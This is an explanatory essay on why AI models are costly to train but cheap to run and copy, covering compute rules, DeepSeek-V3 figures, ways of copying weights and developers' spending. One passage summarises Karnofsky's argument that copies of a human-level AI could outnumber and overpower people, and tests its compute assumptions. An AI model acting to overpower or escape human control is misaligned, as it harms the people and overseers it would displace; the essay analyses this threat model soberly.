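# Why AI models are costly to train, cheap to run and easy to copy

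## What a trained model is, and the ways to copy one

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called **weights**, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through **training**, which they do once for each version of a model. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Using the finished weights to produce answers is called **inference**. It happens every time someone uses the model, and a single answer costs very little by comparison. The weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy like any other.

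The gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of copying one matters to developers, who have to earn back what they spent, and to governments, because a copied model can run without the original developer's control or safeguards. How much of the original value a copier gets depends on what they take, which depends on how a model works.

### Training and inference in a small example

In *microgpt* (2026), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy reduced a language model to 200 lines of code that run on a laptop. The model only makes up first names, and it was trained on a list of 32,033 real ones. Like every language model, it reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token in a commercial model averages about three quarters of an English word. This model has 27 tokens, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name.

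Before training, the model consists of 4,192 small random numbers in nine tables and a fixed recipe, mostly multiplications and additions. The recipe combines the letters so far with the tables to produce 27 scores, one for each possible next token. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities. With random tables, these probabilities are all close to 1 in 27, so the output is gibberish.

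Each training step takes one name from the list, say "emma". The program runs the recipe at every position in the name and looks up the probability it gave to the letter that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the right letter had probability 1, and very large if it had almost none. The program then works backwards through the calculation to find, for each of the 4,192 numbers, how steeply a small increase would raise or lower the loss. If the slope for one number is 4, raising that number by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004. The program shifts every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next name.

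After 1,000 steps, which took about a minute on his laptop, the loss had fallen from around 3.3 to around 2.37. Guessing at random among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3, since −log(1/27) ≈ 3.3. A loss of 2.37 is equivalent to guessing at random among about 11 tokens, since e^2.37 ≈ 10.7. The model still predicted names poorly, though much better than chance.

From then on the numbers stay fixed. In Karpathy's published code, the inference loop only reads the tables. It feeds in the start marker, gets 27 probabilities, draws a letter at random according to them, feeds that letter back in, and stops when it draws the end marker. The first 20 results included "kamon", "karia" and "vialan".

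Even for a model this small, training takes more than a thousand times as much computation as generating a new name. Training ran 1,000 names through the model, forwards and then backwards, whereas a new name takes one forward run per letter. The ratio is far larger for a model that trains on trillions of tokens.

Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and Karpathy says they have hundreds of billions of weights. He adds that none of the differences between his program and a commercial model changes the core algorithm. Commercial models also go through several stages of training. The first, pre-training, is a long run over internet text that produces a model that only continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, the developer replaces the documents with sample conversations and continues training in the same way. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes attempts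 at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The weight file, and why it is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The name generator's 4,192 weights would take up about 17 kilobytes in a file, at four bytes each. A model with 300 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 600 gigabytes, which still fits on one ordinary disk drive.

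Such a file is enough because the model's scores depend only on the text so far and the weights. Anyone who applies the same recipe to the same weights gets the same probabilities, apart from rounding, even without having seen the training data. The recipe is seldom much of a secret, because most leading models are variants of one published design, the transformer, and free software exists to run it. A copier also needs the list of tokens and a few settings, such as the number and size of the weight tables, which developers commonly store with the weights. A closed model may depart from the standard design in ways the file does not explain, in which case a copier without the developer's code would need to do some engineering to run it.

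Someone trained a copy of nanochat, a chat model of about 561 million weights, and put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The accompanying software was written for Nvidia graphics processors. In October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison had an AI coding tool rework the software so that the model ran on the ordinary processor of a Mac.

A model hundreds of times larger will not run like that. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in fast memory, and a large model's weights don't fit in the memory of one chip. Providers therefore spread the model over several graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each weight with fewer bits, but the model loses some quality. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks the 600-gigabyte file to 150 gigabytes.

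### What goes into training

Computation is the most visible input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Data comes next, and developers must prepare what they collect from the internet. They filter the text for quality, remove duplicates, decide how much of each subject to include, and pay people to label examples.

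Failed experiments are easier to overlook. The right settings for a training run depend on the model's size and the make-up of its data, and a mistake at full scale can waste millions of dollars of computation. Karpathy explains that teams therefore run many smaller trainings first to predict which settings will work. Most of those trial models never reach a customer. The fourth input is the skilled people who design the trials, interpret them and keep thousands of chips working together. Their labour matters most in the later stages, where developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it.

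The finished file of weights holds the result of all this work, so RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A company may have tried and dropped dozens of settings before it found a good one, and the file contains only the numbers that the good one produced. Someone who copies the file does not have to buy training chips, prepare data, repeat the failed runs or hire the staff. But the file contains no record of how the developer produced it, so a copier who wants to build the next version has to learn how from scratch.

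### Other goods that are dear to make and cheap to copy

Economists call products like this information goods, because the first copy costs a great deal and each later copy costs almost nothing. Software is a familiar example, since a company may spend years writing a program that someone else can copy in seconds. Similarly, finding a drug molecule that works and proving it safe takes long trials and many failures, but the formula fits on a sheet of paper.

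A copy of a large model costs more to run than a copy of most software. A word processor runs on a computer that its user already owns, and the cost of one more page is too small to notice. A large model occupies expensive chips for as long as it is producing an answer, and for longer if it writes out intermediate steps first, as many models now do. A drug is a closer comparison, because the weights are like the formula and the answers are like the tablets, and a rival who has the formula still needs a factory. Storing a stolen model costs almost nothing, but to serve a million users with it, the thief needs roughly the same hardware as the owner.

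Drugs and model weights are also protected differently. A drug company can publish its formula in a patent and rely on the courts to stop rivals from using it. Developers who keep their weights private rely primarily on secrecy, which they lose once a copy gets out.

### Selling answers and giving away weights

Developers choose how much access to a model they give others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels, and the table shows what leaves the developer's machines at each one.

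| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What leaves the developer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Answers |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs | Answers, often in bulk |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by further training | Answers, including those of the adapted version |
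| Open-weight | Download and run the model | The weights |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within the limits of a licence | Weights, data and code |
| Fully open | The same, and modify and share everything freely | Weights, data and code |

An application programming interface, or **API**, lets a customer's software send queries to a model that stays on the provider's machines. Models in the first four rows are **closed**. Anyone may download the weights of an **open-weight** model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers don't release the training code or data. A developer can withdraw an API in an afternoon but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

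A provider that sells a model's answers reveals some information about the weights with each one, however good its security. Every answer is calculated from the weights and would be worthless to the customer if it did not depend on them. Suppose the name generator sat behind an API that returned only finished names. A customer could request 10,000 names, count the first letters, and learn to within about one percentage point how likely the model is to start a name with each letter.

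Answers can also be used unchanged as training material. Training on conversations follows the same procedure as training on any other text, so a question and its answer form a complete training example, which the customer gets for the price of a query. Providers can disclose less by withholding the probabilities, limiting the number of queries, and hiding or summarising the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its visible answer. They cannot prevent all disclosure without ending the service. What they disclose may not amount to much, since knowing the odds of a name starting with "k" is far from knowing the 4,192 numbers used to calculate them.

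### Four routes to a copy

The most complete way to copy a model is to copy the file itself. An intruder may steal it, an employee may carry it out, or the company may publish it by accident. Security specialists call moving stolen weights out of the owner's network **exfiltration**. The copier gets all the model's abilities and can retrain it to remove its safeguards, but lacks the chips to run it widely, the filters and tools the developer built around it, and every later version. The owner may not notice the copying, because the original stays in place.

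In **model extraction**, an attacker calculates a model's weights, design or exact behaviour from outside, by querying the model or measuring the machine that runs it. Against a large commercial model, the attacker gets exact facts about some part, such as the width of its tables, but not the remaining weights, which are needed to run a copy.

In **distillation**, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is ordinary, and DeepSeek used it to pass abilities from R1 to its own smaller models. Distillation is *unauthorised* when it breaks the terms of the teacher's provider, and providers call this a "distillation attack". The copier gets a model that resembles the teacher on the kinds of question the copier asked, but does not get the teacher's weights or any ability that the answers did not show. The copier must also have a starting model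 and pay for a training run, though the run is sometimes short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. The report adds that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, because it needs an existing teacher, but can speed the spread of advanced abilities, even from closed models.

The last way is to copy the know-how used to train the model, including the training code, the methods, and what the staff learned from failed experiments. The copier can then work out how to train a comparable model and its successors, but doesn't have the finished weights and still has to pay for computation and data. Some of this knowledge is in documents that a thief can steal, but much of it is in the heads of engineers. When they change employers, it is hard to distinguish copying from ordinary competition.

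## The computation that training and inference need

Engineers use two short rules to estimate the computation, in FLOP, that training and inference need. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication.

### Two rules and the ratio between them

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. The program multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum, so each weight takes two operations. Running one token through a model with N weights, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2N FLOP. Karpathy's name generator has 4,192 weights, so it needs roughly 8,000 operations per letter.

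Training adds a backward pass, in which the program works out how to change each weight. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for research on computer code, explains why this pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. At each table, the program calculates the slope of the loss for every weight and for every number that entered the table. It needs the second set of slopes to carry the calculation back to the previous table. Across all the tables, each set takes about 2N operations per token, so the backward pass takes about 4N and the two passes together take about 6N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to compare models of very different sizes.

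Many large models use only part of their weights for each token. In a **mixture-of-experts** model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small calculation picks a few of them for each token. Unused weights add no arithmetic, so N in both rules is the number of active parameters, the weights used for a single token.

The rules give results close to those of fuller counts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 on texts of 4,096 tokens takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, while 6N gives 222 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, the paper gives 2,448 billion and the rule gives 2,430 billion. For a 72-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the rule's result is about 10% too high.

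Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so training a model takes as much computation as running it on three times the number of tokens it trained on. The name generator trained on 1,000 names, so training it took about as much computation as generating 3,000 names. The ratio is the same for a model of any size, because a bigger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to produce each answer.

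### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures needed to apply the rules to a large model. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One token of inference takes 74 billion FLOP, so pre-training took as much computation as about 44 trillion tokens of inference, or 89 billion answers of 500 tokens each. Deng and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000 that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second. That server would need some 70,000 years to generate 44 trillion tokens.

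This count covers only the main run, which took 2.66 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Later stages added about 5%, for a total of 2.788 million. The report's total and its often-quoted cost of $5.6 million both exclude the earlier research and trial runs. The 6ND rule therefore underestimates the computation that someone avoids by copying the model.

The computation used to run a model can quickly catch up with the computation used to train it. DeepSeek released traffic figures for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, which DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces in English. V3 and R1, which share a design and need the same computation per token, together processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The service had cached results for 342 billion of the input tokens because it had already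 processed the same text, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Reloading those results takes very little new arithmetic.

| What one counts | Training | One day of use | Days until use equals training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 44.4 trillion (equivalent) | 776 billion | 57 |
| Tokens without cached input | 44.4 trillion (equivalent) | 434 billion | 102 |
| Chip time | 2.788 million GPU-hours | 43,536 GPU-hours | 64 |

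The best estimate for computation is 102 days, assuming that every day was like the one DeepSeek reported. After that long, a thief who served the same traffic would have used as much computation to run the model as the theft had saved. Measuring chip time instead gives a shorter period, because DeepSeek's chips completed fewer operations per second when serving customers than when training the model.

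### What the rules leave out

During training, the chips have the whole text in advance and can process all its positions together. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips must produce tokens one at a time. For each token, they have to fetch the active weights from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts this at 18.5 gigabytes per token for a single user of R1, with the weights stored at four bits each. Writing 20 tokens per second for that user takes only 1.5 trillion FLOP per second, whereas each of DeepSeek's chips averaged about 330 trillion in training. A chip that serves one person therefore spends most of its time waiting for data, and the speed of its memory, called memory bandwidth, limits how fast it can produce tokens.

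Providers get around this by **batching**, or processing many conversations together so that they can use each weight they fetch for several users. Batching works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, because different conversations use different experts. When two users share R1, the chips still read about 14.5 gigabytes per user for each token. At large batch sizes, the chips may have to load nearly all 671 billion weights, as the German AI company Aleph Alpha points out in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025).

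V3 uses eight of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer to process a token, so each expert handles one token in 32 on average. To give every expert 32 tokens at a time, a provider has to generate tokens for about 1,000 conversations at once. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 GPUs for this purpose. With enough users, this arrangement can keep the chips' arithmetic units almost as busy as an ordinary model would, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). Someone who copied the model but had few users would pay more per token than DeepSeek does.

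Even DeepSeek's chips do fewer calculations per second when generating text than in training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's throughput per chip as 4,026 tokens per second for processing new input and 1,850 for generating text. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that is about 300 trillion FLOP per second for input and 137 trillion for generation. The input rate is close to the training rate because the input is known in advance.

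Inference throughput also depends on the hardware. *DeepSeek R1 · Chip 对比*, a benchmark page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares R1 on Nvidia's GB200 system and AMD's MI325X. At 49 tokens per second per user, the GB200 delivered 6,529 tokens per second per chip and the MI325X delivered 336. At 37 tokens per second per user, the MI325X delivered 636, so raising each user's speed by a third cut its output by almost half.

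The rules also omit **attention**, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, it takes n/(12d) times as much computation as the weights, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. In a model with a width of 7,000, attention would take as much computation as the weights at about 84,000 tokens. Wider models can therefore handle longer texts before attention adds much to the computation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula in which attention's share halves when a model grows eightfold and keeps its proportions and text length.

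DeepSeek-V3 departs from the standard design. If attention accounts for the whole difference between 250 billion and 222 billion FLOP at 4,096 tokens, then at 128,000 tokens, the longest text V3 accepts, attention would need about four times as much computation as the weights. DeepSeek's traffic averaged only 4,989 tokens of context for each token written, so the 2N rule is a fair guide to that traffic but a poor one for very long documents.

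The program stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token for V3, or roughly 350 megabytes for a conversation of average length, and 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B. Batching does not reduce the memory needed per conversation, because each conversation has its own cache, and this memory limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once.

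### How many copies the training cluster could run

DeepSeek trained V3 for 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, which takes about 57 days. In that time the cluster did the equivalent of 44 trillion tokens of inference, or 9 million per second. If each copy of the model wrote 50 tokens per second, the same cluster could run at most about 180,000 copies at once. A "copy" here is one continuous stream of text, since batching lets many streams share one stored set of weights. Each copy would write 16,000 words in about seven minutes. An average person says that many words in a day, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026).

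The practical number is lower. At 1,850 tokens per second per chip, the cluster would write 3.8 million tokens per second, enough for 76,000 streams at 50 tokens per second, if no chips were needed to read input. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second each, and speeding up every stream to 50 would reduce the total. Better software can recover some of the loss. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from each group of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which are similar to DeepSeek's H800s. At that rate, 2,048 chips would support about 114,000 streams. A single stream has a top speed, which *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates at 215 tokens per second for V3 on H100s, so the owner could not use the whole cluster to run a few extremely fast copies.

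Holden Karnofsky made a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. AI systems might therefore outnumber and overpower people, he argued, without being cleverer than them. The table compares his assumptions with the figures for V3.

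| | DeepSeek-V3 at 50 tokens per second | Karnofsky's human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Computation to run one copy | 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second | 10^14 FLOP per second |
| Copies for one year, from the same total | 28,000 | about 300 million |

Karnofsky's system takes 300,000 times as much computation to train as V3 but only 27 times as much to run. By the 3D result, if his copies also worked at 50 tokens per second, the training would have to cover about 1.7 × 10^17 tokens, or 11,000 times as many as V3's. There probably isn't that much collected text, so most of the tokens would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's own practice attempts. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation a transformative AI might need, and he warned that he was simplifying it. He was describing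 a system that nobody had built, so the V3 figures don't refute him, but they show that his number depends on a training run far larger, relative to the computation needed to run the model, than V3's. The lower efficiency of writing would reduce his total by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with 11,000.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a smaller claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips like DeepSeek's could run at most about 9 million streams of a model with V3's active parameters, or 900,000 if the model had ten times as many. His claim is therefore plausible on computation alone, although he also expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would use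 more of the capacity.

### Trading one cost for the other

Within limits, developers can choose whether to use more computation in training or in inference. A model's quality depends on both its size and its training data, so a smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on more data. Suppose the larger model has N weights and trains on D tokens, and a model with half the weights needs four times the data to match it. Training the smaller model takes 12ND operations instead of 6ND, but each token of inference takes N instead of 2N. The smaller model makes up for its extra training computation after 6D tokens of use. With V3's training data and DeepSeek's February traffic, that would take about 205 days. Longer training also makes a small model more expensive for rivals to reproduce, though anyone who steals it can still run it cheaply.

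The opposite choice is to use more computation on each answer. A model can match one trained with more computation by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by making several attempts from which a program picks the best. Someone who steals the model still needs this extra computation for every question.

*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, collects estimates of how far training compute and inference compute can be traded for each other. Training a smaller model for longer can cut inference compute by a factor of up to about 5, but takes about 16 times more training compute. Making repeated attempts at a problem can cut training compute by a factor of up to 1,000, but only if checking an answer takes little compute, and inference compute then rises by a factor of up to a million. As a rough average,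 Epoch AI assumes that using ten times more of one kind of compute cuts the other by a factor of ten.

From this it argues that a developer's training and inference totals should be of similar size. A company that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference, for example, could train ten times as much, cut inference to a tenth and deliver the same quality with 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. It should keep shifting computation until a further small shift saves nothing. If multiplying training by 10^β allows the company to divide inference by 10^α, it reaches that point when α times the inference total equals β times the training total. With α = 2 and β = 1, two-thirds of the computation should go to training. One total should exceed the other more than tenfold only if α and β differ by more than a factor of ten, and the estimates don't show that.

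The known figures give this argument some support. Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. (*Photons = Tokens* gives his figure as 100 billion words a day, which would be about 48 trillion tokens a year.) Training on 10 trillion tokens, roughly what models of the time used, takes as much computation as inference on 30 trillion. A year of traffic at DeepSeek's February level, excluding cached input, would take 3.6 times the computation used to train V3.

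Google's traffic fits Epoch AI's argument less well. Its models processed about 980 trillion tokens per month by mid-2025, according to *Photons = Tokens*. For training to use as much computation as one month of that traffic, a single model would have to train on 327 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as V3. But the traffic covers all of Google's models, some of them probably small, and Google trains more than one. Epoch AI accepts that the known ways of reducing inference computation may run out, and that developers cannot foresee demand. Its argument is more useful for explaining why a developer would try to balance training and inference computation than for predicting the balance for a very popular service.

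### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The 3D result applies when the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write it. Generating each token of an attempt takes a forward pass of 2N operations, and training on that token takes another 6N. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts generation separately from the forward and backward passes for this reason. A token of reinforcement learning therefore takes about 8N operations, as much as four tokens of inference instead of three.

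A quarter of that arithmetic is technically inference, although developers count it as training. Its share of chip time is larger because chips do arithmetic more slowly when generating text than when training. At the speeds DeepSeek's chips reached in training and in generating text for customers, generation would take over two-fifths of the time. The share rises if the developer discards some of the attempts without training on them.

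Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total computation in early 2025. *DeepSeek‑R1* reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. The company capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens at first and later at 65,536. Even if every attempt had reached its cap, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens, and the whole process would have taken roughly 2% of the computation of V3's pre-training. The 3D estimate is therefore still good for models of that period, but it becomes less reliable as developers expand reinforcement learning.

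Reinforcement learning also raises the cost of using the finished model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so customers get the benefit only if they pay for more inference. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. The score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, but only from 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

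Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also attributes much of the benefit to longer outputs but gives reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, Ord had few data points, and better training methods can make the gains steeper. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to reach a score of roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score.

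The same chips often do both training and inference. DeepSeek used its chips to serve customers by day and moved some of the chips to research and training at night, when demand fell. It also trained V3 partly on outputs that its R1 series had produced by inference. In unauthorised distillation, another company's model produces the outputs and the copier's own chips do only the training, which takes about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the student model.

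## What developers spend on training and on inference

The final training run, which produces the weights a company releases, accounts for a minority of what the company spends on computing for research and development (R&D). Few developers publish these figures, but two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In a study for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the disclosures to estimate how much of the money went into final runs.

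### Final runs and the research before them

The listing documents give a total for R&D compute but no cost for any single model, so Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final training runs. They divided the FLOP needed to train each released model by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rental price.

The uncertain part of the estimate is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. The study assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips, the midpoints of both ranges give 1.1 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $2.5 million. Across the full ranges, the cost varies from $1.2 million to more than $5 million. Companies pay for training some months before a model comes out, so the study compared each year's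 spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later.

| Company | R&D compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

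Epoch AI estimated that for every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent about nine more on other R&D computation, such as scaling experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data (training text written by models). OpenAI had published no accounts when Epoch AI made the estimate, but accounts that leaked in 2026 put OpenAI's total R&D expense for 2024 at $7.81 billion, which is enough to include $5 billion of computation.

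The share that MiniMax spent on final training runs is the least certain. A large part of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes research on video. The total is also uncertain. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, nearly the same as the study's figure for twelve months. If spending from the last quarter of 2024 has to be added to that, the share spent on final runs was below 22.6%.

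Z.ai's share is probably also too high, because its disclosed spending covers only fees to outside computing providers and not the hardware it owns. For reinforcement learning, the study's main text uses a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but its appendix uses 1% to 10%. The lower range would at least double the estimated cost of that stage. Some of these errors raise the estimated share of final runs and others lower it, but none looks large enough for final runs to account for most of the spending.

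The shares measure spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs or while engineers look for faults, whereas a final run keeps them busy.

A rival who learns which methods worked, without taking the weights, can skip much of the research but still has to pay for a final run. Denain and Wu therefore predicted that companies trailing the leaders would spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It looks weaker still without the video models, because MiniMax's share then drops to about the same as Z.ai's.

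### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost for a large model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. The company's technical report acknowledges that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

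The figure is the price of a final run, so the comparable OpenAI figure is the roughly $500 million it spent on final runs for several models in 2024, not the $5 billion it spent on all R&D compute. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did at the three companies in the table, all of DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That range is only a rough guide because it depends on counting V3 as DeepSeek's whole output for a year.

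US agencies have since raised a different objection to the $5.6 million figure. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation and claimed that DeepSeek used data from American models to help train V3 and R1. The agencies argue that the figure leaves out the true cost of that data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

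How much the objection raises the estimated cost depends on what "true cost" means. If it means what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the amount was probably small. The advisory gives a total of billions of tokens for all six companies. At a hypothetical price of $60 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $600,000, about a tenth of DeepSeek's figure. The companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

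The cost is far larger if it means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data without a teacher model. That would include some of the research that went into the American models, and nobody has published an estimate. If the agencies are right about the data, $5.6 million is still a fair figure for the cost of V3's final run, but a company without access to a stronger model could not have matched V3 by spending that much plus the cost of its own research.

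### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research and on customers

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the blogger Ed Zitron obtained them, the *Financial Times* verified them and OpenAI declined to comment. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, of which $19.18 billion was R&D.

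OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its service, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. Inference is the likely reason, according to TechSpot. The accounts don't separate computation from other expenses, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which rents it computing capacity, give an idea of how much computation went to each use. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under R&D and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If nearly all of that was for computation, OpenAI spent about $1.75 on research and training for every dollar it spent on serving customers. The payments total $16.6 billion, close to the $16.3 billion that press reports gave for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

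Some inference on OpenAI's models doesn't appear in its accounts. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the computation when it sold access to those models through its cloud service, and OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity used for those sales at up to roughly a quarter of OpenAI's own. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the computation when cloud companies resell its Claude models, and it counts all the revenue as its own. Its accounts are therefore a better record of what it costs to serve a company's models to all their users.

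Anthropic made those accounts public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, with the standard warning that the information is incomplete and may change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

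| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computation and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

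Serving customers took at most 44% of the computing bill in the first period and 27% in the second. The news site estimated the last row by subtracting the two rows above it from the total. That row includes staff using Claude for their own work, so part of it is inference. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between training, research and customers.

The low share spent on serving customers may also reflect a shortage of chips. Anthropic's filing describes demand as higher than the available computing capacity, so the company would probably have spent more on serving customers if it could. It also orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a sudden rise in demand increases revenue before it increases costs. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computation in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

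The filing also lets outsiders check the press reports they had relied on. Journalists had reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computation in 2025. The draft prospectus puts the figure at $7.3 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The earlier reports were about 7% too low, a small error for an estimate of a private company's spending.

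### Staff and data

Anyone who copies a model also avoids another large cost, which is skilled staff. Epoch AI divides the expenses of three companies into computation, staff and other costs. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, and those for Anthropic come from press reports published before its filing.

| Share of expenses | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) | Anthropic (2025) |
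|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 45% | 59% | 42% |
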